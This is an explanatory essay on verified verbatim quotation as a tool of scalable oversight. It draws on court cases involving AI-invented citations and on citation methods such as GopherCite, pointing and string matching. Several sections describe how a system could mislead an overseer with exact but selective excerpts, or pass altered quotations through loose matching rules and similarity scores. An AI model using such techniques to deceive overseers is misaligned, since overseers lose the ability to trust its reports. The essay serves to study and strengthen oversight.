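# Verbatim quotation as a checkable primitive for scalable oversight

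## What a verified quotation is and what an overseer needs it for

A verified quotation is a passage that an AI system presents as the exact words of a source and that a program has then found in that source. The program follows a stated matching rule, which might, for example, ignore differences in capitalization and spacing. Besides quoting a text, a system can also paraphrase it or use it to argue for a conclusion.

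AI safety researchers are interested in quotation because of scalable oversight, the problem of finding methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The overseer is the person or model that must decide whether to accept a system's answer. An overseer who has not read a source can still use a program to confirm that the quoted words appear in it. It is less clear whether this makes quotation a more reliable signal than paraphrase or argument, since exact words can also mislead.

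### Leiske v. Kidd

In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advancement of legal fees, filed a brief in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Their side had used a generative AI tool to revise the text. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) recounts that the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted filing the brief without verifying the citations, blamed the oversight on a paralegal's review, and submitted a corrected version. That version removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. It still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the company they serve. *Perconti* contains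 no such principle and concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". The plaintiffs won the fee dispute in February, but the court kept the issue of the brief open, and in July Will ordered the lawyer and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to show cause why they should not be sanctioned. Both apologised and asked the court not to sanction them, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) dates the sanctions opinion to November 13. The court ordered the lawyer to pay it $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief but did not sanction the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, an entry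 in an online register of AI incidents.

The correction made the brief harder to check without making it more accurate. With the quotation marks in place, the brief contained two claims about a decision, that the law was as stated and that the court had used those words. Anyone could refute the claim about the words with a text search. Removing the marks left only the claim about the law, and to refute that, someone had to read the decision and judge what it held.

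An earlier case before the same judge comes close to a controlled comparison. In April 2025 a litigant without a lawyer filed a motion that the judge suspected was written with help from a generative AI tool. Will (2025), in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, examined three of its citations. Two attributed a specific sentence to a real decision. Will searched for each sentence in a legal database covering all state and federal courts and found it only in the motion itself. The third citation credited a decision called *Terramar* with a point about the court's discretion in disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Will caught this error only by knowing that *Terramar* concerned a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery.

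Will also asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision containing one of the invented sentences. It cited *Terramar* for something similar, which was plausible but wrong. The database search had correctly returned no decision. The litigant argued that some of the quoted language "was paraphrased rather than verbatim" and that the principles still held. Will called this untrue and denied the motion with prejudice, so the litigant could not bring it again.

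Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a software vendor. The database records invented decisions, false quotations and misrepresented decisions under separate headings. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten invented decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. The database can include only errors that somebody noticed, and it probably understates misrepresentation the most, because detecting a misrepresented decision requires reading it, while a search can reveal a false quotation.

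### The overseer who has not read the source

Scalable oversight deals with several kinds of gap between a system and its overseer. A system may write a proof that the overseer lacks the mathematics to follow, or a program too long for anyone to review. Quotation concerns a narrower gap, in which the system has read a source that the overseer has not read but would understand given the time. A judge, for example, can read any decision that a brief cites but may not have time to read them all. If a brief cites thirty decisions of 8,000 words each, a person reading 240 words a minute needs nearly seventeen hours to read them, while a program can search all thirty for the quoted sentences in about a second. Experimenters reproduce this gap by hiding a text from a judge, who then hears two AI systems argue for opposing answers (debate) or one system argue for a single answer that may be wrong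 (consultancy).

Overseers need verified quotations because a system can misreport a source even when it has the text in its input. Many legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, found that such products still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer models may well do better, but even at a lower rate, an overseer would still be unable to tell which answers were wrong.

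### What the overseer can check cheaply

A paraphrase is hard for an overseer to check. The overseer can confirm that the cited source exists and ask whether the statement fits what they already know. Beyond that, someone has to find the relevant passage and decide whether the paraphrase means the same thing. A false paraphrase is harder to check than a true one because there may be no passage to find, and the reader then has to go through the whole source to establish that nothing in it supports the statement.

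An overseer who reasons well can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises without opening the source, because the steps are laid out. For a mathematical proof from axioms that everyone accepts, that check is enough. But when a system argues from a document, at least one premise is a statement about that document, and unless the system quotes it, that premise is a paraphrase, with the same problems as any other paraphrase. The reasoning in a legal brief, for example, can be valid even if no court ever laid down the rule it starts from. The overseer also sees only the premises that the system included.

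A quotation commits the system to a specific string of characters. Let *R* be the text of the source, *q* the quoted passage, and *N* the normalisation step, which removes differences such as case, spacing or quote marks before the comparison. The check passes if *N*(*q*) occurs as an unbroken stretch of *N*(*R*). It requires no knowledge of law or medicine, and two people who run it on the same texts with the same normalisation get the same result.

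If the search doesn't find the quoted words and the stored text is complete, the quotation is false. If it does find them, the overseer knows the words are in the source, but not yet whether they bear on the question. The overseer can then compare the claim with a sentence or two of the original, which is much less work than reading 8,000 words and doesn't require trusting the system to summarize accurately.

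### A running example

An invented trial report, two sentences long, makes the differences concrete:

> The drug did not reduce relapse overall. In patients under 40, relapse fell from 30% to 18%.

An overseer who has not seen the report asks an AI system whether the drug reduces relapse. Here are five possible answers.

| What the system hands over | Result of the string match | What the overseer comes to believe |
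|---|---|---|
| Honest paraphrase: relapse was no lower overall, though it fell among patients under 40 | No match | True |
| False paraphrase: the trial found that the drug lowers relapse | No match | False |
| Altered quotation: "The drug did reduce relapse overall." | No match | False, unless the overseer heeds the failed check |
| Exact but misleading quotation: "In patients under 40, relapse fell from 30% to 18%." | Match | False: the drug appears to work for patients in general |
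| Both sentences, quoted exactly | Match | True |

An exact-text search of the report fails for both the honest and the false paraphrase, so it cannot tell them apart. The failure doesn't count against either one, because a paraphrase doesn't claim to reproduce the report's words. The altered quotation does, so a failed search counts against it. Its only change is the omission of the word "not", which a program will detect even though a hurried reader could easily miss it.

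The exact but misleading quotation is the difficult case, because every character is genuine and the system has only left out the sentence before it. A shorter excerpt can mislead even more. The report also contains the words "reduce relapse overall", so a system could write that the drug was found to "reduce relapse overall". The quotation would pass the match, but the claim would mean the opposite of what the report says.

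Requiring an exact match restricts a system more when the source is short. A text of *n* words contains *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unbroken passages, if each begins and ends at a word boundary. The trial report has 17 words and therefore 153 such passages. A system that must quote one of them cannot introduce a figure or a patient group that the report lacks, whereas a system that paraphrases can write anything about the trial. A document of 10,000 words contains about 50 million passages. Most are useless fragments or near-duplicates, but the rest still give a system plenty of genuine material with which to create a false impression.

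### Five questions

A quotation has to pass five checks before an overseer can rely on it. A program can fully carry out one of them, and the other four require some judgement or care beforehand.

1. Is the source record authentic? The source record is the fixed collection of texts against which the program checks quotations. If someone has forged the trial report, or if the system can edit the stored copy, an altered sentence will match perfectly. *An v. Archblock* contains a less obvious version of the danger. The legal database had already taken in the litigant's motion, so a program that searched the whole database and reported only "found" or "not found" would have approved both invented sentences on the strength of the document that invented them. The overseer needs to obtain the record independently, fix it before the system answers, and search the particular document that the system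 cites.

2. Is the passage in it? Here the program decides, but a person has to choose the matching rule. A rule that treats "30 %" and "30%" as different will reject honest quotations over a space. A rule loose enough to skip short common words would let "The drug did reduce relapse overall" through.

3. Does the passage support the claim? Claim support concerns what the quoted words establish when somebody reads them alone, and it comes in a strict and a lenient form. Suppose the claim is that the drug cut relapse from 30% to 18% in patients under 40, and the quotation is the report's second sentence. The sentence supplies the age group and both figures. It does not mention the drug. On the lenient standard, under which the words need establish only some part of the claim, the quotation passes. On the strict standard, under which they must establish every part, it fails. The *Terramar*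 citation would have failed either way, since no passage in a decision on a motion to dismiss could have supplied the point about discovery.

4. Does it represent the whole? A quotation can support its claim strictly and still be a misleading excerpt, that is, an exact quotation that leads the reader to a belief the whole source would not support. If the system claims only that relapse fell from 30% to 18% in patients under 40, the second sentence establishes every word of it, and a doctor who wanted to know whether to prescribe the drug generally still goes away with the wrong idea. What the doctor lacks is coverage, the share of the relevant facts in the source that the answer presents. An overseer who has not read the source has no direct view of what is missing. Courts, which have faced this problem for far longer than AI developers, often let the other side put in the rest of the document.

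5. Does the overseer use it properly? Someone has to run the check, read the passage, and give it no more weight than it can bear. The *Leiske* brief went wrong here even though everything needed to catch the errors already existed. Its signer was no novice: Brinsa reports that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a pilot of the AI search tool that helped to draft the brief, and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. Under the court's rules the duty to make a reasonable inquiry stays with the lawyer who signs, and Will wrote that relying on a paralegal does not discharge it, much less relying on an AI program. Among the things that the July order told the lawyer to explain was whether the paralegal's cite-checking edits had ever made it into the final brief.

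## How a model is made to produce exact passages

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and software picks the next token according to those scores. When a model quotes a sentence from a document in its input, it generates the quotation in the same way as the rest of its answer, so it can get a word wrong.

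Developers deal with this in four main ways. The table shows each applied to the two-sentence trial report from the previous section ("The drug did not reduce relapse overall. In patients under 40, relapse fell from 30% to 18%.").

| Method | What the model receives | What comes out | Errors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The report and an instruction to quote it | An answer with a quotation that the model has written out itself | None, until a program checks the quotation |
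| Constrained decoding | The same, while software blocks any token that would depart from the report | An answer with a quotation | Altered or invented wording |
| Pointing | The report with its sentences numbered | An answer with a sentence number, which software replaces with the sentence | Altered or invented wording, and excerpts shorter than a sentence |
| Selecting first | The report, then the model's own selection of passages | Passages, then an answer based on them | Evidence that the model looks for only after writing its answer |

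### Prompting

Most people start with prompting because it works with any model and needs no special software, but the model can miscopy text it has been given. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random key sequences, and counted an output as correct only if it matched the target exactly. Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, succeeded 52% of the time on average. They did best on code (77%) and worst on contracts (14%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the larger models in the test, reached 56% on contracts.

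Some errors were slips in the middle of a passage, as when a model wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" in one long key. In other cases the model continued past the end of the passage or stopped too soon, as when it returned only the first sentence of a laboratory procedure. A string match would catch the changed letter but miss the overlong and truncated passages, because all of their words are in the source.

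The contract scores probably make copying look harder than it is, because the model also had to find the right clause and return it in JSON, a structured data format. Qwen3-8B's score on contracts rose from 16% to 96% after fine-tuning on examples of the task, so much of the difficulty seems to have been with format and boundaries. How often a model quotes exactly also depends on the model and the instruction. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) reports rates from 40.6% to 95.0% under a prompt that did not demand exact wording.

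### Constrained decoding and GopherCite

Constrained decoding intervenes at the moment when software picks the next token. Let *A* be the set of tokens that would continue a passage in the source, and *p*(*t*) the probability that the model gives to token *t*. While the model is inside a quotation, the software replaces *p* with

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*a*), summing over all *a* in *A*, if *t* is in *A*, and *p*′(*t*) = 0 otherwise.

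In the trial report, only "not" can follow "The drug did", so the model cannot write "The drug did reduce relapse overall", however high it scores "reduce". The software has to keep track of the whole passage so far. "Relapse" occurs twice in the report, once before "overall" and once before "fell", so a mask based only on the last word would allow "The drug did not reduce relapse fell from 30% to 18%."

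The best-known early system of this kind is GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022). The AI company DeepMind built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and put text from the resulting pages into the model's input. It then generated a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, in that order, each between its own opening and closing markers.

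A finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed list of states, followed these markers. It had seven states:

1. At the start, it allowed any token.
2. Inside the claim, it again allowed any token.
3. After the claim, it required the model to begin a title.
4. Inside the title, it allowed only the exact title of a page in the input.
5. After the title, it required the model to open a quotation.
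6. Inside the quotation, it allowed only tokens that began a quotation from the pages, continued it or ended it.
7. After the quotation, it allowed any token, so the model could go on to another claim.

The implementation of constrained decoding was a prototype, and Menick and colleagues still penalised the model during training for quotations that did not match the source, wrong titles and very short quotations. A developer who uses constrained decoding therefore has reason to run the string match afterwards.

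The order of the parts matters too. Because the claim comes first, the probability of the whole output factors as

P(claim, quotation | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quotation | claim, question, pages).

The model produces an answer and then finds a passage to go with it. Menick and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that the quotation reflects why the model gave the answer.

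No good set of training examples existed, so the team prompted the original Gopher to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations and paid contractors to rate them. The raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The team fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that were rated both plausible and supported. After only 60 training steps, the model produced perfect quotations around 75% of the time, even without the constraint.

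Raters also compared pairs of answers. The team used 33,242 comparisons, most of them made by these raters, to train a reward model, a smaller model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train GopherCite to produce answers with high predicted scores. They also used the reward model at answering time, generating as many as 64 candidates and keeping the one that scored best. The reward model was given the question, the claim and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, so it could not lower a quotation's score for what the quotation left out.

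On 115 short factual questions, raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), the figure was 67%. Much of this performance came from choosing among several candidate answers. With a single attempt at each question, the best results were 61% on the factual questions and 46% on the ELI5 questions.

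GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if its best candidate answer scored below a threshold. When the team set the threshold so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, raters approved over 90% of its answers to the factual questions and over 80% of its explanations. An overseer who can send the remaining questions to a person might well accept that trade-off.

A supported answer could still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

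Later work has found that constraining a model's wording can make its answers worse. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) required a model to follow each claim with a document identifier and an exact passage. If the model broke the format, their software made it try again up to three times, with more randomness each time, and discarded the output if it still failed. They scored how much each quoted passage overlapped with the correct one, from 0 to 100. The constraint raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.8 to 55.1 on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but lowered Gemma-3-12B's score from 28.8 to 20.8 on biomedical questions.

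Yeginbergen and colleagues also tried a looser approach, in which the model wrote freely and software replaced any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document, provided that the two shared enough words. This raised Qwen's score on the Wikipedia questions further, to 61.9. But such repairs can hide the model's errors from an overseer. For example, "The drug did reduce relapse overall" shares six of seven distinct words with the report's first sentence, well above their threshold of 0.7, so the software would restore the missing "not" without the overseer knowing.

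A strict mask also leaves the start and end of a passage up to the model. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues applied one to their three small models, the average score barely changed, from 51.9% to 51.6%. On contracts it fell to zero, because the models had to place each clause inside JSON. Their own method, CopyGen, adjusts the model's logits slightly instead of masking tokens. It measures the gap between the logit of the next source token and the highest logit among the other tokens. This gap is usually large when the model is copying correctly, and errors cluster where it is close to zero. CopyGen is trained to raise the source token's logit where the gap is small inside a passage and to lower it at the end. It raised the average score to 70.3%, a large gain but still far from guaranteeing exact passages.

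### Pointing

In pointing, the model identifies a passage by number instead of copying it, so it cannot miscopy the text. Software numbers the sentences or paragraphs of the source before the model sees them, the model writes the numbers beside its claims, and software fetches the text. If the model gives a number that doesn't exist, the lookup fails and the error is obvious.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, trained two open models to do this with documents of up to 128,000 tokens. A model could cite one sentence, such as the fifth, or a range, such as the fifth to the eighth. To make training examples, the team had an existing model write a question and answer about a long text. Software used the answer to retrieve 128-token chunks that were likely to be relevant. The model then attached the chunks to statements in the answer and narrowed each chunk to the relevant sentences.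 Finally, the team discarded examples with too few citations, which left 44,600 examples.

*LongCite* measured citation recall (*R*), which is how fully the cited sentences support the answer's statements, and citation precision (*P*), the share of citations that are relevant, with GPT-4o as the judge. It combined the two as *F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The smaller LongCite model, LongCite-8B, scored 72.0, against 65.6 for GPT-4o. Its citations averaged 85 tokens, compared with 220 for GPT-4o. Length matters because a model could get full recall by citing the whole document every time. *SelfCite* (2025) uses the same benchmark and also tracks citation length.

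Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, built a similar system called "deterministic quoting". *Deterministic Quoting*, by mattyyeung, explains that the software divides reference documents into chunks of about a paragraph and gives each a unique reference string. The model still writes out its quotations, along with these strings. The software discards the model's text, looks up each string, and shows the original paragraph on a blue background. If a string matches nothing, the software treats the quotation as invalid. The strings need some care because two documents may both have a "Section 1: Introduction", and a collection may hold several revisions of one guideline. A string that points to an outdated revision would retrieve exact text that no longer applies.

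In a preliminary test on 60 questions, all the text in the blue boxes was exact. The quoted text was relevant 92% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary retrieval system, a difference of about one question. The share of answers with invented material outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%. This drop is more encouraging, but 60 questions are too few to establish it firmly.

Anthropic now offers pointing as a standard feature. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, software splits plain-text and PDF documents into sentences, the model writes citations in an internal format, and software converts these into the quoted text and its location, given as a character range for plain text or a page range for a PDF. An earlier version of the same documentation describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". This does not guarantee that the model will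 cite anything. A prompt that asks for only JSON may produce few or no citations, and developers have to check that each piece of extracted data has one. Anthropic (2025) reported at launch that, in internal tests, the feature improved recall by up to 15% over most customers' own implementations.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, recommends that the model give a source identifier and that the developer's software resolve it. It suggests citing blocks of text by default because line ranges, though more precise, are harder for the model.

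Many features called "citations" give the overseer no passage to check. In OpenAI's file search tool, a citation contains a file name, a file identifier and an index. An OpenAI engineer explained in the forum thread *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?* that the index marks where the citation belongs in the answer, not a location in the file. The start and end positions described in Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* also refer to the answer. For a web source, the metadata includes the page's address, title and domain, but for documents from a retrieval tool it can also include the text.

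### Why exact wording leaves the choice open

Constrained decoding and pointing both restrict a model to presenting genuine passages as quotations, but the model's own scores still determine which passage it presents. In the formula for *p*′, masking removes the tokens outside *A* and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so a passage that ranked highest for a bad reason still ranks highest.

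Having the model point to whole sentences shrinks the set much further, from the trial report's 153 passages to three: the first sentence, the second, or both. The model then cannot quote "reduce relapse overall" without the "not", but it can still mislead the doctor about the drug by quoting the second sentence alone.

Menick and colleagues measured how much the choice of passage matters when the quotation is exact. They took factual questions with known correct answers, paired each answer with different passages from the right Wikipedia article, and asked raters whether the answer was plausible and supported by the passage.

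| Passage shown with the correct answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| A random sentence | 3.5% |
| The first sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| The sentence closest in vocabulary to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| The passage that a human annotator chose | 83.5% |

Every one of these passages would pass a string match. The team also tried constrained decoding on Gopher before any fine-tuning, with only a few examples in the prompt. On the ELI5 questions, raters approved 20.7% of the answers. They approved 42.1% when the model wrote an answer without evidence and software then found the most similar sentences to use as evidence. The two set-ups differed in other ways, but constrained decoding alone did not make Gopher good at finding evidence.

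A document's position can also affect the choice. Yeginbergen and colleagues used biomedical questions with an average of five documents each, and 81.8% of citations went to the first two.

### Selecting first and writing afterwards

In select-then-write methods, the model first picks passages from the source and then writes an answer from them, so each sentence comes with its evidence attached. In the systems above, the model often writes a claim first and then looks for a passage to cite for it. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports that selecting passages first produced far shorter citations than earlier methods and cut the time people needed for fact-checking by almost half, with little effect on accuracy.

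Selecting passages before writing the answer doesn't make them exact unless the selection step uses pointers or some other form of extraction. The writing step can also go wrong. A model that correctly selects the trial report's second sentence can still write that the drug works for everyone. If the writing step receives only the selected passages, a poor selection limits what the answer can include.

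A system can avoid errors in its own writing by returning only passages from its sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that does this for research papers. Every word of its output is exact, so its quality depends entirely on which passages it selects. On 100 pairs of a query and a section of a paper, the best large language model scored 48.7 out of 100 for overlap with the words that human annotators had highlighted. A much smaller 150-million-parameter model trained for this one task scored 53.6.

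These scores are low partly because people find the task hard. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators reduced a 4,700-character section to one 92-character sentence, while in another paper they kept three-quarters of a 1,902-character section. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist in parsing might have judged differently.

### What exact passages cost

Some true answers are not stated in any passage. The trial report implies that relapse fell by 12 percentage points in younger patients, but the number 12 does not appear in it, so a reader has to subtract one figure in the second sentence from the other. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which could be supported only with a list of every president's occupation. GopherCite could offer only one quotation per answer. Pointing allows several, but answers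 that combine documents remain harder to cite. LongCite-8B scored 80.8 for its citations on English and Chinese questions about single documents and 60.3 on questions that drew on several Wikipedia articles.

Asking for citations can also make answers worse. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 with and without an instruction to cite, and average correctness was lower for all of them with the instruction. GPT-4o's score dropped from 78.2 to 69.4. The team attributes the drop to the models having seen little of this format in training. Their results fit this explanation. LongCite-8B, which was trained to answer with citations, scored 71.7 when citing, while a version trained to answer without them scored 67.6.

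Methods differ in how much time and text they require. A model that writes out its quotations must generate every word, and GopherCite's best results on factual questions required 64 candidates per question. Pointing to a passage takes only a few tokens per citation. Anthropic does not count the quoted text as output, although numbering and instructions make the input slightly longer. Copying can be faster than ordinary generation, because software can propose a long stretch of the source at once and keep as much of it as passes a check. CopyGen made the three small models about 15 times faster on average.

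Model developers also have reasons to discourage exact reproduction. A model that repeats passages from its training data may infringe copyright or reveal private information. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to avoid this. They gave a model the first 64 tokens of documents that it had probably seen in training and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. They kept the 16,000 segments that it reproduced most closely, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. (Quote-Tuning, another training method, rewards the opposite.)

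The training reduced copying, but it also made the models worse at quoting on request. For Llama3.1-8B, the share of book excerpts that the model largely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%. Its success rate when asked for the opening of a well-known book or poem fell from 26.5% to 1.5%, even though a rough match counted as success. For Tulu3-8B, a model trained to follow instructions, that rate fell from 28.0% to 5.5%. A variant of the training avoided most of this loss by adding a line to the training prompts stating whether copying was allowed. Tulu3-8B then recalled 27.5% of the quotations with permission and, without permission, reproduced 7.6% of a set of web excerpts, down from 19.9% before the training.

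Chen and colleagues tested only text that the models had memorised, not whether a model with this training becomes worse at copying a contract or a trial report from its input. If the habit carries over to such copying, prompting would be affected most. Constrained decoding would still prevent paraphrase inside a quotation, though the model might open fewer quotations. A model that points to sentence numbers would not need to reproduce any text.

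## Checking that the passage is in the source

A program that checks a quotation compares two strings of text, which have often come through different software. A court's decision may reach the program as a PDF with words split across lines, while the model writes plain text. The matching rule has to allow for such differences without accepting altered quotations.

### The matching procedure

The system under oversight supplies a quotation and names the document and section that it comes from. The check then has six steps.

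1. Fix the source record. Before the system answers, the overseer saves a dated copy of every document that the system may quote.
2. Locate the cited section. The program looks up the document and section that the system named, and stops if either does not exist.
3. Normalise both strings. The program applies the same function to the section and the quotation. For example, it might turn any run of spaces or line breaks into a single space.
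4. Search for the quotation. The program looks for the normalised quotation as an unbroken stretch of the normalised section, starting and ending at word boundaries.
5. Handle ellipses and brackets. If the search fails and the quotation contains an ellipsis or a bracketed change, the program splits it there and searches for the pieces in order, each one after the end of the last.
6. Return "verified" or "unverified", with the reason for any failure.

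Without the word boundaries in step 4, the program would find "effective in older patients" inside "ineffective in older patients". It would also find "0% to 18%" inside "relapse fell from 30% to 18%" in the trial report from the first section.

Ellipses and brackets are harder to deal with. Writers have good reasons to use them, such as shortening a long sentence or replacing "it" with the name of a drug. But a system could quote the trial report as "The drug did ... reduce relapse overall." Both pieces occur in the report, in that order, and the only missing word is "not". "The drug did [significantly] reduce relapse overall" would pass in the same way. A program could limit the length of the gap, but omitting one short word can reverse the meaning. It is safer to return a separate result, such as "verified with changes", and show the reader the omitted words.

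An overseer should respond differently depending on why the check failed. If the cited section does not exist, the system may have used another edition of the document. If the words occur elsewhere in the document, the reference is wrong but the quotation is genuine. If the words occur nowhere in the document and the stored text is complete, the system has altered or invented them.

### Why honest quotations fail

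Many honest quotations fail the check because of how software stores text. Word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones. PDFs split "reduce" into "re-" and "duce" at the end of a line, and can insert a page number or running header in the middle of a sentence. Scanning software misreads letters. Chatbots format their answers in markdown, which puts asterisks around words to make them bold or italic, and a model that quotes such an answer tends to leave the asterisks out.

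In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They tested whether AI models help professionals such as notaries and auditors break their profession's code of ethics. An AI judge read each model's answer alongside the relevant clause of the code. When the judge found a violation, it had to quote the words of the answer that broke the clause, so a reader could check the verdict.

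The judge produced 1,343 quotations for clauses that prohibit something. A strict search found 62% of them in the answers. It missed 288 because the judge had dropped the markdown symbols. The judge had shortened or reordered another 133, and only 85 were absent. When the team ignored formatting and counted partial matches, the share found rose to 94%, just short of the 95% target they had set in advance.

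The strict search therefore rejected 506 quotations, of which 85 were missing from the source. An overseer who treated every rejection as an invented quotation would have been wrong about five times out of six, and would probably soon have begun ignoring the warnings. The 94% figure is too high, though, because a system can remove a "not" by shortening a quotation. After markdown is stripped out, 84% of the quotations match the source exactly, which is a fairer measure of how often the judge quoted accurately. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human specialists, so most of the failed quotations probably came with sound verdicts.

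Punctuation alone can also put one model ahead of another. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, models had to extract parents' concerns from ten synthetic interviews and quote the parent's own words for each concern. The matching rule removed spaces and applied Unicode NFKC, which replaces variant characters, such as the full-width digits used in Chinese text, with ordinary ones, but it kept punctuation. GPT-5.4 had 15 of its 32 quotations pass, and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had 13 of 32. When the researchers also ignored punctuation, each model had 19 pass.

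Human experts had also chosen quotations from these interviews, and all 17 passed the original rule. This suggests that the rule did not reject carefully copied quotations. Other developers could also test a rule on quotations they know are exact before using it on a model's output.

A checker can also break without anyone noticing. When Anichkov and colleagues adapted their software from Russian to English, they found twelve steps that had fallen back to Russian or lost track of the language, yet still reported success. One step searched English text for banned words using a Russian list, so it never found any. A quotation checker could fail similarly if it recognises quotations by their straight quotation marks and the model writes curly ones. It would find nothing to check and report no errors. To guard against this, a developer can have the program report how many quotations it checked,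 and occasionally plant an altered one to see whether the program catches it.

### What looser rules let through

Each difference that a program ignores rescues some honest quotations and lets through some false ones. The examples below are invented.

| What the program ignores | Honest quotation that now passes | False quotation that also passes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | "the drug did not reduce relapse", quoted in mid-sentence | "It cost us", where the source has "It cost US taxpayers" |
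| Punctuation | Straight quotation marks for curly ones | "1.8%", where the source has "18%" |
| All spaces | "relapse fell", where a PDF has "relapsefell" | "The drug is nowhere", where the source has "The drug is now here" |
| Hyphens at line ends | "reduce", where a PDF has "re-" and "duce" | "The director resigned", where the source has "The director re-signed" |
| Markdown symbols | Words that the source prints in bold | Words that the source has crossed out |
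| Raised and full-width characters | "18%" for the full-width version | "102", where the source has "10²" |
| Confusion of 3 and 8 in scans | "18%", where a poor scan has "13%" | "13%", where the source has "18%" |

Two loose matching rules can together pass a misquotation that would fail under either one alone. If a program ignores both capitals and punctuation, the trial report becomes "the drug did not reduce relapse overall in patients under 40 relapse fell from 30 to 18". A system could then quote the report as "The drug did not reduce relapse overall in patients under 40", and the quotation would pass even though, according to the report, relapse fell in those patients.

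Developers can avoid many of these errors by converting characters to a standard form instead of deleting them. If the program turns curly quotation marks into straight ones and leaves full stops alone, it can still detect the end of a sentence and distinguish 1.8 from 18. Scanning errors are harder to handle because the stored text is wrong. When a quotation doesn't match the text of a scanned document, a person may need to check the page image.

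### Similarity scores

Some developers use a similarity score instead of an exact search. A common one is

*s* = 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total length of the two strings. Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. The program accepts a quotation if its score reaches a threshold, such as 0.8.

The first sentence of the trial report has 40 characters, including spaces and the full stop. If a system deletes "not" and the space after it, 36 characters remain, and all of them match. The score is 2 × 36 / (40 + 36), or about 0.95. The altered sentence therefore passes a threshold of 0.8, even though it means the opposite of the original.

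Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of 0.95 would narrowly reject this altered sentence, but it would accept the same deletion from a sentence two characters longer. In a 400-character paragraph, the deletion would score 0.995. Accurate quotations can also score lower than false ones. Suppose the source stores the sentence in Markdown, with "did not" in bold and "relapse" in italics. The formatting adds six asterisks, so an exact copy of the words without them scores 2 × 40 / (40 + 46), or 0.93. No threshold can accept that quotation and reject the one without "not", because the score depends on how many characters differ and not on what they mean.

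Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, used this kind of score to measure how accurately small models quote. Their code labels a quotation "exact" if it scores 0.8 or more, "partial" if it scores at least 0.5, and "inaccurate" otherwise. It compares the quotation with the whole retrieved passage, not just the part the model quoted. An exact quotation of length *q* from a passage of length *p* therefore scores 2*q*/(*q* + *p*), which reaches 0.8 only if the quotation is at least two-thirds as long as the passage. If the passage is the 92-character trial report, the labels are as follows.

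| Quotation | Are the words exact? | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reduce relapse overall" | Yes | 0.39 | Inaccurate |
| The first sentence | Yes | 0.61 | Partial |
| The second sentence | Yes | 0.71 | Partial |
| Both sentences, without "not" | No | 0.98 | Exact |

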